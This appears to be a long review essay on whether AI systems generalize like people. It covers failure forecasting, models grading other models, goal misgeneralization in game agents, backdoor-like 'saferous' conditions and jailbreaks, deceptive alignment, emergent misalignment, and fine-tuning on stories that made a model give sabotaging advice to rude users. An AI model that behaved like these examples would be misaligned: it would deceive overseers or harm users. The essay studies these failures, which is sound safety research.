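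A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. Comparing the two shows both that the model will probably fail and why, since the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is 2.

To make more precise forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program for each of 15 language models. The program estimated the model's chance of answering a question correctly from the question's ratings and a measure of how easily the answer could be guessed. They compared this method with a program that used averaged word representations and with a language model fine-tuned to forecast from the question's text. The table gives each method's AUC, which measures how well it ranks questions the model gets right above questions it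 gets wrong.

| Forecasts from | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word representations | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

A forecast based only on a model's average score would be the same for every question, so its AUC would be 0.5. Forecasts based on the demand ratings did much better, even on benchmarks absent from the forecaster's training data. Their probabilities were also well calibrated, differing from the actual success rates by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

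These forecasts are for particular questions, but they are only probabilities. With an AUC of 0.75, if a model gets one question right and another wrong, the forecasts rank the two in the wrong order a quarter of the time. The decline on new benchmarks was also steepest for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for the older GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to their set of questions, which missed some combinations of demands and had too few questions hard enough for the best models to fail. If they are right, a better set would help, but it would keep becoming too easy for the newest models. *Scales++* (2025) has since used 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions.

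The scales draw on human psychology, but they require models to be much less humanlike than the argument does. The forecaster is fitted to each model separately, so it can work even when a model is strong where people are weak. However, the model's successes must vary with demands that people can name and rate. Rating tasks for logic or medical knowledge would not have revealed that a network was relying on the metal token in an X-ray.

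Researchers can predict some failures from how a model was trained, before they test it. R. Thomas McCoy, who led the experiment with 100 copies of BERT, took this approach with colleagues in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). Because language models first learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, the team reasoned that the models should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should not matter. Decoding a simple cipher is one such task, since the same rule recovers every message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, and only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

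A person who had learned the cipher's rule would probably not expect so large a difference, but someone who knew how the model was trained could predict it. This reasoning extends to tasks that nobody has tried, unlike fitted lines. It identifies the kind of item on which failure is more likely, but not how often or on which items the model will fail. It also requires knowing what the training rewarded. Developers now train models further by rewarding correct solutions, so a forecast based on word prediction alone leaves out part of what shapes a current model.

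### The cost of sharing people's mistakes

None of these methods can locate every failure, so people also check a model's answers. For a checker, a model with humanlike mistakes is a worse partner. Suppose a person and a model are each right 90% of the time, and let q be the share of cases that both get wrong. They are then both right in 0.8 + q of the cases and match in 0.8 + 2q. Unrelated errors would make them match in 0.82. Putting these numbers into the formula for error consistency (κ), which measures shared mistakes beyond chance, gives

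κ = (0.8 + 2q − 0.82) / 0.18, and therefore q = 0.01 + 0.09κ

The table applies this to 1,000 cases, in which the model makes 100 errors.

| κ | Both wrong | Model errors the person gets right | Cases where only one is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 | 90 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

If a person and a model erred on exactly the same items (a κ of 1), the person could in principle predict all of the model's mistakes from her own, but she would catch none of them as a checker. In the 2020 comparison of image classifiers, κ with ResNet-50 was 0.068 for people and 0.711 for the network CORnet-S. If all three were 90% accurate, a person would catch about 84 of every 100 ResNet-50 errors, and CORnet-S would catch about 26.

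The calculation overstates how much the checker helps. It assumes that she works out her own answer before seeing the model's, and that someone then settles every difference correctly. At a κ of 0 there are 180 differences to settle, and the checker is wrong in half of them. If she defers to a model that sounds confident, or overrules it whenever they differ, most of the benefit disappears.

Humanlike mistakes are also easier to anticipate, an advantage the formula leaves out. A radiologist who knows that faint shadows are hard for her can guess that they are hard for a humanlike model too, and send those scans to a specialist. This protects patients only if she can tell which cases she is likely to get wrong. If she is confidently mistaken and the model makes the same mistake, she will neither predict the error from her own judgment nor catch it when she checks the model's answer.

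### When models check models

The same arithmetic applies when the checker is another model. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied language models that grade or train other language models. They measured similarity with a version of κ that counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options. For example, if two models give the first of two options probabilities of 49% and 51%, their top answers differ, but this measure treats the models as nearly alike.

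Nine models, working without an answer key, graded 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions. The researchers measured each model's true accuracy and its similarity to the graders on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Every grader gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. The similar models were often more accurate, which explains part of this correlation. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct, although they had scored 41% and 51%, respectively, on the multiple-choice version.

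Differences between models' mistakes also helped in training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels produced by small models, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose 7.4 points from 75.1%, passing the small models' average of about 79%. The larger models gained more on tasks where their mistakes had differed more from the small models', since labels can correct a model only on questions it would otherwise get wrong. This relationship remained, but was much weaker, after the researchers accounted for the difference in accuracy.

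Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models and found that more accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when the models came from different companies. If this continues, models will become worse at checking one another while their mistakes become harder for people to spot. The evidence is limited because the models date from 2024 or earlier, the researchers measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, and the results are correlations. To show that similarity causes the bias, researchers would need a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

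Training every model to make humanlike mistakes would probably add to the problem. Suppose two models and a person are equally accurate. Each model copies the person's result, right or wrong, on its own randomly chosen half of the cases, and whether it gets the rest right is independent of the others. Each model then has a κ of 0.5 with the person. Both models copy her on a quarter of the cases, so they have a κ of 0.25 with each other, even if they were built in completely different ways.

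With newer models, checking answers against a different model can catch many more errors than asking the same model again. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, tested models on counting objects and finding the right place to click on a screen, and flagged an item when two answers disagreed. A second, cheaper model caught 61% of the misses made by OpenAI's GPT-6.1, while asking GPT-6.1 again caught only 17%. The second model also flagged more items, so people would have more to check.

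Catching a mistake is easier than correcting it. On 600 clicking tasks, GPT-6.1 missed the target 13.67% of the time when it could zoom in before answering. Combining three such attempts lowered the miss rate to 12.67%, and a simple vote among three different models lowered it to 12.33%. Adding a step that scored and compared the three models' suggestions lowered it to 9.33%. Using different models had produced more correct answers, but voting often failed to select them.

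Shi and colleagues also found an easily caught mistake that a person would be unlikely to make. Shown a picture of 173 shapes, GPT-6.1 listed all 173 correctly but gave totals that added up to 188. It wrote a perfect list for 20 of 50 such pictures, but gave wrong totals for 19 of those 20. A short program can correct this by counting the entries in the list, without any knowledge of how the model processes images. Using the list instead of the stated totals reduced the counting errors of GPT-6.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 71% to 84%.

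### Limits of the human standard

A system that generalized as people do would not be dependable everywhere, because people also fail in unfamiliar conditions. In the experiments that Geirhos and colleagues analyzed, people recognized about 96% of ordinary photographs but only 75% of black silhouettes. The networks did even worse, but a system that matched people would still get a quarter of the silhouettes wrong. Its answers would need checking, and a person would be a poor checker if they missed the same silhouettes.

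People also differ from one another, so a model has no single human pattern to match. Suppose two people are each 90% accurate and have a κ of 0.331, the agreement between people on the images that mixed shape and texture. By the same formula, both will be wrong on about 40 of 1,000 images, and only one will be right on about 120. On each of those 120, a model can match only one of them in being right or wrong. Developers could aim for the majority answer of a large group, but then no user could predict the model's mistakes exactly from their own.

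Requiring a model to err like people can mean requiring it to perform worse on tasks where it outperforms them. On the checkerboard images in the LAION-C study, for example, the best model would have had to give up most of its lead over people to match their mistakes. A developer might instead want a model to be humanlike where people are right and accurate where they are wrong, but people's behavior can't show how the model should generalize in the cases they get wrong.

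When a problem is too hard for anyone available to solve, there is no human answer to compare a model's answer with. Disagreement between two models still reveals an error, because they can't both be right. But Shi and colleagues prove that no one can in general certify from the outputs alone which of two reports is more accurate, because different situations can lead to the same outputs. Deciding between the models requires outside evidence, such as a measurement or labels from related problems that people can solve.

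## Does the argument carry over from image classifiers to agents with goals?

Most of the systems discussed so far give single answers, such as a label for a photograph. An agent, such as a program that plays a video game or drives a car, takes a series of actions, each of which affects the situation it faces next. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, a program gives it a numerical reward for good results, and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. For an agent, humanlike generalization would include pursuing the intended goal in new conditions, as a person who understood the task would.

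### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing how agents generalize. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching any obstacles. A program can generate any number of different levels, and the agent gets a reward only for collecting the coin.

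Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that earned points only for getting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout training, but in the training levels, going to the end always meant getting the coin.

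An agent that runs to the end of a level will still pick up many coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels, and a simple program that kept moving right and jumped at random got it in 55.5%. They think the agent's small lead may come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

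Running to the end is consistent with at least two unintended goals, moving right and reaching the wall. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable.

| Goal | Coin at the end | Coin moved | End wall passable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Runs to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the wall | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Stays at the wall |
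| Move right | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Goes through the wall |

The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave the highest values to positions at the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same levels.

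A forecaster who knew that the agent moved right could have predicted all 114 results, even though a person who understood the game would not play this way. Langosco and colleagues also report that the behavior was consistent across random seeds, whereas retrained copies of the language model BERT varied widely. An agent can therefore generalize in an unhumanlike way and still behave very regularly. But the researchers could identify this agent's goal only by building levels in which the possible goals led to different actions, and to do that they first had to think of moving the coin.

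### Two goals that fit the same training

Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit, in new conditions, of a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define it by three conditions that must hold in the new setting:

- The model has the capabilities it needs to achieve the intended goal.
- Its behavior does not fit the intended goal.
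- Its behavior does fit some other goal.

Under this definition, a model has a capability if a suitable prompt or a little extra training would make it do the task well. An agent that fell into the lava whenever the coin moved would fail the first condition because it lacked skill. The definition concerns only behavior, so the model need not represent a goal internally or desire anything.

The cause is the same as for shortcuts in image recognition. The agent is rewarded for getting the coin, but in every training level a reward for reaching the end of the level would have been identical. Training therefore leaves the intended goal ambiguous, and the agent's inductive bias determines which goal it learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it depends on simpler features or provides more frequent feedback than the intended one.

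In one experiment with frequent feedback, an agent earned a reward for opening chests and needed a key for each. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In later tests there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

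The agent ran past the coin even though its rewards were already right, so better rewards would not have helped. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes this failure, goal misgeneralization, from goal misspecification, in which developers train a system on an objective that doesn't capture what they want. Developers could eliminate misspecification and still get an agent that misgeneralizes its goal.

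The problem also occurs without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the model had to ask the user for their values before answering. When given 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. Its behavior fit the goal of asking at least one question before answering, and so did all ten examples. A person would be very unlikely to generalize this way.

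In other cases it is less clear what a person would do. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This resembles the conflict between texture and shape in image recognition, except that the right choice depends on whether the designers meant the agent to seek yellow things or lines. A photograph of a cat shows a cat whatever the photographer had in mind. This suggests that humanlike generalization matters more for goals than for recognition, because a system that filled gaps in its instructions as people do would more often arrive at what people meant.

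People do not all generalize the same way. In Malhotra and colleagues' experiment, they split almost evenly between shape and color. Langosco and colleagues compared their agents with the intended goal, not with people who had learned from the same mazes, so their results do not show how often a person would have chosen the gem.

More varied training can supply the missing information. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent ignore it much less often, even though the incentive was small: an agent that always ran to the end would have lost at most 2% of its total reward. A position rule was harder to remove in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

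A person can also supply the information directly. Aligned AI, a company where some of the Armstrong team work, developed a method that let an agent explore 50 of the new levels without any reward. The method then produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to getting the coin and going right. An agent that pursued both got the coin in 65.4% of levels. When a person looked at one picture for each goal and chose the intended one, the figure rose to 71.7%. That choice resolved the ambiguity in the training levels, and the agent did not have to generalize like a person to use it. However, the method is proprietary, it was tested on only one game, and the agent needed experience of levels with moved coins.

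### Safe and "saferous"

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) generalize the problem by adapting a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Let E be any condition that holds throughout training but stops holding once the system is in use. They define "saferous" as safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe response in training is therefore also saferous, so a developer who believes she has trained a system to be safe has trained it equally well to be saferous.

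For example, if all the training conversations were in English, E could be "the user writes in English". A saferous system would pass every test in English but give dangerous answers in Welsh. Ebtekar and colleagues note that most jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules) can be seen as introducing such a condition.

They show by counting why the data cannot exclude such rules. Suppose there are n possible situations with k possible answers to each, and a learner has seen the right answers to m of them. The number of rules that fit everything it has seen is

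kⁿ⁻ᵐ

and for any unseen situation, each of the k answers follows from an equal share of those rules. With ten yes-or-no situations, of which the learner has seen eight, four rules remain. Two of them give "yes" for the ninth situation and two give "no". A learner that treated all rules as equally likely would therefore do no better than guessing on the ninth, however well it knew the first eight.

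Even a learner that prefers certain rules because they worked on similar problems needs some preference that comes from outside the data. It is generalizing from problems it has seen to one it hasn't, so the same count applies.

This proves that a learner needs an inductive bias, but not that the bias must be human, because nothing in the proof concerns people. Ebtekar and colleagues propose a different bias, toward rules that a short program can produce from the information available to the learner. They prove that, on one standard measure of forecasting, another method can do much better only if its code already contains extra information about the data. No computer can carry out their method exactly, but they cite evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate it.

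A preference for short programs would often favor "safe" over "saferous", since the second adds a condition. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a short word for "saferous" and none for "safe", the preference could be reversed. Ebtekar and colleagues answer that the relevant language is whatever the learner has access to, including anything its developers give it. Human knowledge can therefore help, because people know what they mean by "safe" and can supply examples, definitions and corrections. A learner could use these without making the same mistakes as a person in other cases.

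Their theory also separates failures that a better general-purpose algorithm could fix from those that none could. Some image classifiers, for example, identify water birds by the water behind them. A better algorithm could help if the ideal learner would avoid this mistake given the same photographs. If the ideal learner would make it too, the developer has to find out what she knows that the learner doesn't. The theory is less useful for agents, because its proof covers forecasts in which a learner can assign probabilities to several outcomes, but not settings in which it has to commit to one action.

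### What an agent does with the wrong goal

When an image classifier applies the wrong rule, it mislabels an image, but the error doesn't affect which image it sees next. An agent can skillfully pursue the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit colored spheres in an order it did not know at first. During training, an expert bot visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always used a wrong order, the agent skillfully avoided obstacles as it followed that bot and received repeated penalties. It kept following the bot even though its observations included the penalties.

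When its view was turned upside down instead, the agent got stuck in one place. Competently following the wrong bot was more harmful. It left the agent with a reward well below zero, while an agent that does nothing or acts at random in this world usually ends up with 0 or 1.

Agents also influence their own later inputs. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earned points for apples and lost them when monsters caught it. It could pick up shields, each of which destroyed a monster on contact and was used up. The agent was trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields made sense. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters, which put it in a situation it had rarely met in training. It kept collecting shields and got fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced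 periods without monsters and did not have this problem.

In a third game, the change came from the agent's own improvement. The agent earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned it more reward. Once it became good at chopping, it usually cut down the whole forest and then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave enough trees standing. Testing the clumsy agent would not have revealed the problem, because that agent could not yet cut down the whole forest.

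Some statistical forecasts are less dependable for agents because agents can change the conditions they face. Miller and colleagues' explanation of why classifiers' accuracy in fog follows their accuracy on clear photographs assumes that the change in conditions doesn't depend on which classifiers are tested. But the changes an agent causes depend on its behavior, and two agents with the same training score may cause different ones. Testers can reduce this problem by running agents for longer, as Shah and colleagues did with test episodes eight times as long as those in training.

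An agent might behave well during training only because it recognizes that someone is testing it, which could be a case of deceptive alignment.

### Sharing nearly every bias

If a deceptive agent and an honest one would earn the same rewards in training, inductive bias helps determine which one training produces. Some alignment researchers have therefore looked to texture bias, a known case in which networks and people learned different rules, though they disagree about its cause.

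One explanation attributes image networks' reliance on texture mostly to their training data. Developers usually train these networks on random crops of each photograph. A small crop of an elephant may contain plenty of skin but no complete outline, so a network trained on such crops has to use texture. According to this explanation, networks trained on larger crops learn shape as people do. Its supporters add that a network modeled on the primate visual system also relied more on texture than on shape, which suggests that the usual architecture is not the cause.

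Others reply that asking whether data or bias matters more makes little sense, because with either one fixed, a suitable choice of the other could produce almost any rule. The image experiments fit this reply. Repainting the training photographs changed which cue a network preferred, so the data mattered. But when a network trained that way learned from the same new objects as the human participants in Malhotra and colleagues' study, it still learned a different rule than they did, so the bias mattered too.

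According to the reply, people and neural networks must both strongly prefer simple rules, since both generalize well in many situations. But simplicity alone doesn't single out the intended goal, because "move right" is at least as simple as "get the coin". People and AI systems could therefore share 99% of their inductive biases and still differ in ways that matter for safety.

The 99% figure is illustrative, since nobody has measured such a share, but the logic holds in small examples. In the cat and elephant example, two networks that differed only in their starting weight on shape disagreed about every image with conflicting cues.

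If this is right, overall likeness to people is weak evidence about goals. A model could score close to the human-to-human ceiling on error consistency and still differ from people in the one preference that separates an intended goal from an unintended one. Defenders of humanlike generalization would have to say which human preferences a system needs, and test for those. But the argument shows only that such a difference is possible. It gives no reason to think the differences between people and AI systems lie mainly in how they generalize goals.

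### Selecting among ready-made behaviors

Researchers can study how training selects one behavior over another by building a model that starts with several. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" before each of 375 multiple-choice questions. They wrote answers for two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. After training on 1,500 such answers, a small version of Google's Gemma 3 replied as Alice about half the time and as Bob the rest.

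They then used reinforcement learning on only the questions with label A, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. The model came to reply as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, and its accuracy under label B fell from 40% to 0%. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Training on label B had the opposite effect.

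Barzdukas and colleagues also analyze a simplified model in which training changes only the weight wᵢ of each behavior, meaning how often the model uses it. A behavior's weight depends on a score, and in their setup training changes that score at the rate

wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where rᵢ is the behavior's average reward in training and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture. If Alice earns 0.6, Bob earns 0 and the weights are equal, r̄ is 0.3. Alice's score then rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. What either would do under label B has no effect on the result.

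Suppose the mixture also contained Carol, who answers correctly under both labels. Carol behaves as the developers want, but under label A she earns the same reward as Alice. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when behaviors tie for the highest reward, one that starts with more weight than another increases its lead as long as some worse behavior remains. If Alice started with more weight than Carol, training would widen her lead. This is a simple example of inductive bias, in which a preference from before training decides between behaviors that earn equal reward.

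In a version with six labels, the researchers built a model that learned to refuse under whichever three labels they left out of training. In another version, where the labels were years, training on tasks from 2025 improved the model on those tasks but not on tasks from 2026 or 2027. After further training on 2026 tasks, it still performed poorly on 2027 tasks. A developer who kept retraining such a model on the latest data would see good results each time, but the model would still fail the following year.

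Barzdukas and colleagues planted these behaviors and acknowledge that natural failures may look quite different. The experiments show that a model can succeed in training and fail completely elsewhere, but not how often this happens. They also show how much predictability depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who knew which behaviors the model contained and what training rewarded could have predicted the refusals, but a user who had seen it answer only questions with label A would have had no reason to expect them.

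### Testing requirements the system has not met

Developers rarely know what behaviors a model contains, so they need a method that works without that knowledge. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes a condition under which testing can provide a guarantee. The paper replaces the single training objective with a large collection of requirements, each with its own measure of loss, source of examples and threshold for acceptable loss.

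For example, a self-driving car trained to imitate human drivers could learn to roll slowly through stop signs, as many people do. It could also improve its average imitation score by predicting more accurately how people position themselves on wide roads, while getting worse at handling rare hazards. If ordinary driving and hazard handling must each meet a separate threshold, better imitation on wide roads cannot make up for collisions.

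To test a finished system, the developer draws new requirements at random from the same population that the training requirements are meant to represent. For each one she calculates the violation, which is zero if the average loss is within the threshold and otherwise the square of the excess. She then compares the average violation on the population with the average on the training requirements. To estimate the difference to within ε with probability 1 − δ, the simplest version of the test needs

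N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε²

new requirements, with 1/ε examples of each, both rounded up. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, that is 3,506 new requirements with ten examples each. It also takes an equal number of fresh examples from the training requirements. Because losses run from 0 to 1, an average violation of 0.1 could still mean that one requirement in ten fails as badly as possible. A smaller ε gives more assurance, but halving it quadruples the number of requirements.

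The guarantee holds for any system, whatever its architecture or inductive bias, including one that generalizes nothing like a person. Within the tested population, this supports the view that safe behavior does not require humanlike generalization. The difficulty is choosing the population. If it includes levels with the coin in the middle, a large enough test will expose the agent that always moves right. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing requirements that capture people's intentions remains an open problem. If some condition E holds in every requirement the developers think to write, a saferous system can pass all 3,506.

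## Do language models extend trained traits the way people would?

The game-playing agents learned from scratch in worlds that contained little besides coins, walls and monsters, so nothing inclined them toward the goal a person would have inferred. Language models first learn to predict human writing word by word, in a stage called pre-training. To continue a story about a man who secretly wants the job his friend is applying for, a model needs some understanding of what such a man would do. If the model draws on that understanding when a developer later trains it to be more honest, its other traits may shift in ways people would expect. Goal misgeneralization would then be easier to foresee in a chatbot than in the agent that ran past the coin.

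### Choosing a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea into a theory in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on the AI company Anthropic's alignment blog. They argue that a language model learns during pre-training to imitate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and science-fiction robots. Later training turns the model into a product, mostly by selecting and refining one persona, a helpful character they call the Assistant.

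In the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, each training example serves as evidence about who the Assistant is. The update resembles Bayes' rule:

new weight of a character ∝ old weight × chance that this character would give the trained answer

Suppose a model gives 99% of the weight to an honest programmer and 1% to a malicious one. The honest programmer leaves a security hole in 2% of programs by accident, and the malicious one leaves a hole in 80% on purpose. Training on one program with a hole raises the malicious programmer's weight to 29%, and training on a second raises it to 94%. But if the user had asked for a program with a hole, perhaps for a class on security, both programmers would have supplied one, so the weights would not change.

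The theory therefore predicts that training a model on a narrow behavior will also produce the traits that usually accompany that behavior in people or fictional characters. It also predicts that training on the same answer will have different side effects depending on what the answer implies about the character who gives it. Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about the Assistant's psychology, much as a teacher thinks about what a child will learn from praise.

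Marks and colleagues limit their claim about humanlike generalization to intentions. Language models have asserted that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry", mistakes that few people who write as well would make. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the underlying model's limited abilities. Similarly, an author who believes that water boils at 50°C will write a chemist who believes it too, even if the chemist is meant to be an expert. The weakness of this defense is that almost any strange behavior could be explained as a poor performance of a humanlike role. It also doesn't help users predict which sums the model will get wrong.

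Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant's character explains. On one view, the network is like a simulation engine with no aims of its own, so understanding the character is enough to understand the behavior. On the opposite view, the network has alien goals and uses the Assistant as a mask, which it could drop in some untested condition. An intermediate possibility is that the network has a simple mechanism for switching between personas. For example, if training rewarded keeping users in conversation, the network might learn to switch personas whenever a user seemed bored, even if no persona cared about holding the user's attention. Marks and colleagues expect that much heavier training after the text-prediction stage could make the theory less accurate.

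### Insecure code and old bird names

The best-known test case predates the theory's publication. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes in response to ordinary programming requests. The models then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, add that when the training examples included insecure code only after a certain trigger, the wider misbehavior also appeared only after that trigger.

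Hunter and colleagues count this among several results that surprised researchers. Marks and colleagues also call it surprising but say their theory explains it, since a person who hides security holes in other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious. The theory's core idea had circulated since at least 2022, but explaining a known result is still easier than predicting it.

Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported two stranger cases in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). A model trained to use archaic bird names began answering other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by giving the number of US states as 38. Another model learned to respond like the good Terminator from the second film. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model behaved like the evil Terminator from that film.

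People do not learn this way. A birdwatcher who memorizes old names for birds does not forget that the last twelve states joined the US, and a programmer who writes faulty code for a security course does not start wishing for human extinction. The models' changes are humanlike in a different sense, because they resemble the inferences people make about someone else. A reader who found those bird names in an undated letter would guess that the letter was old, and someone who caught a colleague hiding security holes would doubt his character in general.

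Before training, developers would therefore do better to ask "What would I conclude about someone who did this?" than "What would I become if I practiced this?" With the second question, they would have missed all three results. With the first, they might have predicted the results for the insecure code and the birds, though it still leaves several answers open. A colleague who hides security holes could be malicious, careless or playing a joke, and each explanation implies different behavior elsewhere.

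Developers can also change what an example implies. In a technique called inoculation prompting, they add a request for insecure code to the training prompts and leave the insecure answers unchanged. The model then does not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying. The researchers who introduced the technique suggest that it works because the request makes the answer less surprising to the model, so training has less to change. Both explanations predict the same result, so the technique's success does not favor either one.

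Experiments on models' internal activity give more direct support for the claim that training draws on characters the model already contains. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in that activity that seems to represent a persona. Fine-tuning normally made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced this to 0.0%, while removing an equal number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to a model without this fine-tuning also produced misaligned answers.

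*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that training on insecure code wears away the model's earlier safety training. Both processes could happen at once, but they should have different side effects. If training selects a character, the side effects should depend on what the examples imply about the person who wrote them. If it wears away safety training, even quite different examples should push the model in the same direction, back toward how it behaved before safety training.

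The effect is also uneven, with some questions drawing far worse answers than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could help predict its detailed alignment scores afterwards. Some of the pattern was therefore already in place before the harmful training.

### Learning from characters in stories

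Training on fiction can change a chatbot too. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of the stories, the person asking becomes rude and the helper, still friendly in tone, starts giving subtly harmful advice. The other 5,900 stories contain no insults or sabotage.

The researchers then had another AI play a user asking for advice on topics like medicine, money and home safety. They ran 720 conversations with a polite user and 720 with one who turned rude. The fine-tuned model never gave harmful advice to the polite user but did so in 16% of conversations with the rude one. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with a rude user. In one conversation, a model gave careful advice about a circuit breaker that kept tripping, but after the user insulted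 the model, it recommended bypassing the breaker.

Revenge for an insult is a very human motive, but a novelist who invents a vengeful character does not usually turn on her readers. The persona theory also has some trouble explaining the model's behavior, because the training examples showed the Assistant writing a story on request, which is weak evidence that the Assistant is spiteful. *Story Imprinting* notes a possible conflict with the theory because the stories contained only human characters.

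The model copied some characters more than others. In another experiment, helpful characters began talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters talked about crows. The fine-tuned model picked up the helpful characters' habit more often, and across many such experiments the Assistant tended to copy the characters it most resembled. A person could have guessed that, but would have found it harder to guess that characters from Yale or Cambridge would influence the model more than otherwise identical ones from less prestigious universities.

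A developer could easily overlook this kind of influence in the training data. In another set of stories, used to fine-tune a different model, the helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets while their posture and gestures suggested that they disliked the work. The model became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks, even though the helpers never stated their dislike and checking their advice for errors would have revealed nothing.

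### Measuring spillover across 24 traits

Hunter and colleagues measured many traits at once to see how often a model's traits change together as a person's would, which single surprising results can't show. They call a stable tendency, such as flattering users or seeking power, a propensity. Spillover is the change in one propensity caused by training or prompting for another. The 24 traits they measured include cooperation, narcissism, honesty combined with humility, willingness to take risks, claiming to be sentient, and compliance with harmful requests.

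They tried to strengthen each trait in four ways:

- telling the model to show it, in standing instructions placed before the conversation;
- putting eight example answers in the prompt;
- fine-tuning the model on 50 example answers;
- reinforcement learning, with a score for the trait as the reward.

They used a small model called Qwen3.5-9B, the version of it that had only been through pre-training, and a larger model, Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Only the first received all four treatments. After each treatment, another AI scored the model's answers from 0 to 100 on every trait, using at least 100 test questions per trait. The researchers converted each score s with

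L(s) = ln((s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s))

which spreads out scores near 0 and 100. The spillover from trait A to trait B is then

S(A → B) = (average L for B after strengthening A − average L for B before) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the converted scores for B across the original model and all the versions treated in the same way. If every answer scored 50 before and 80 afterwards, L would rise from 0 to 1.37. With a σ of 2, the spillover would be about 0.68.

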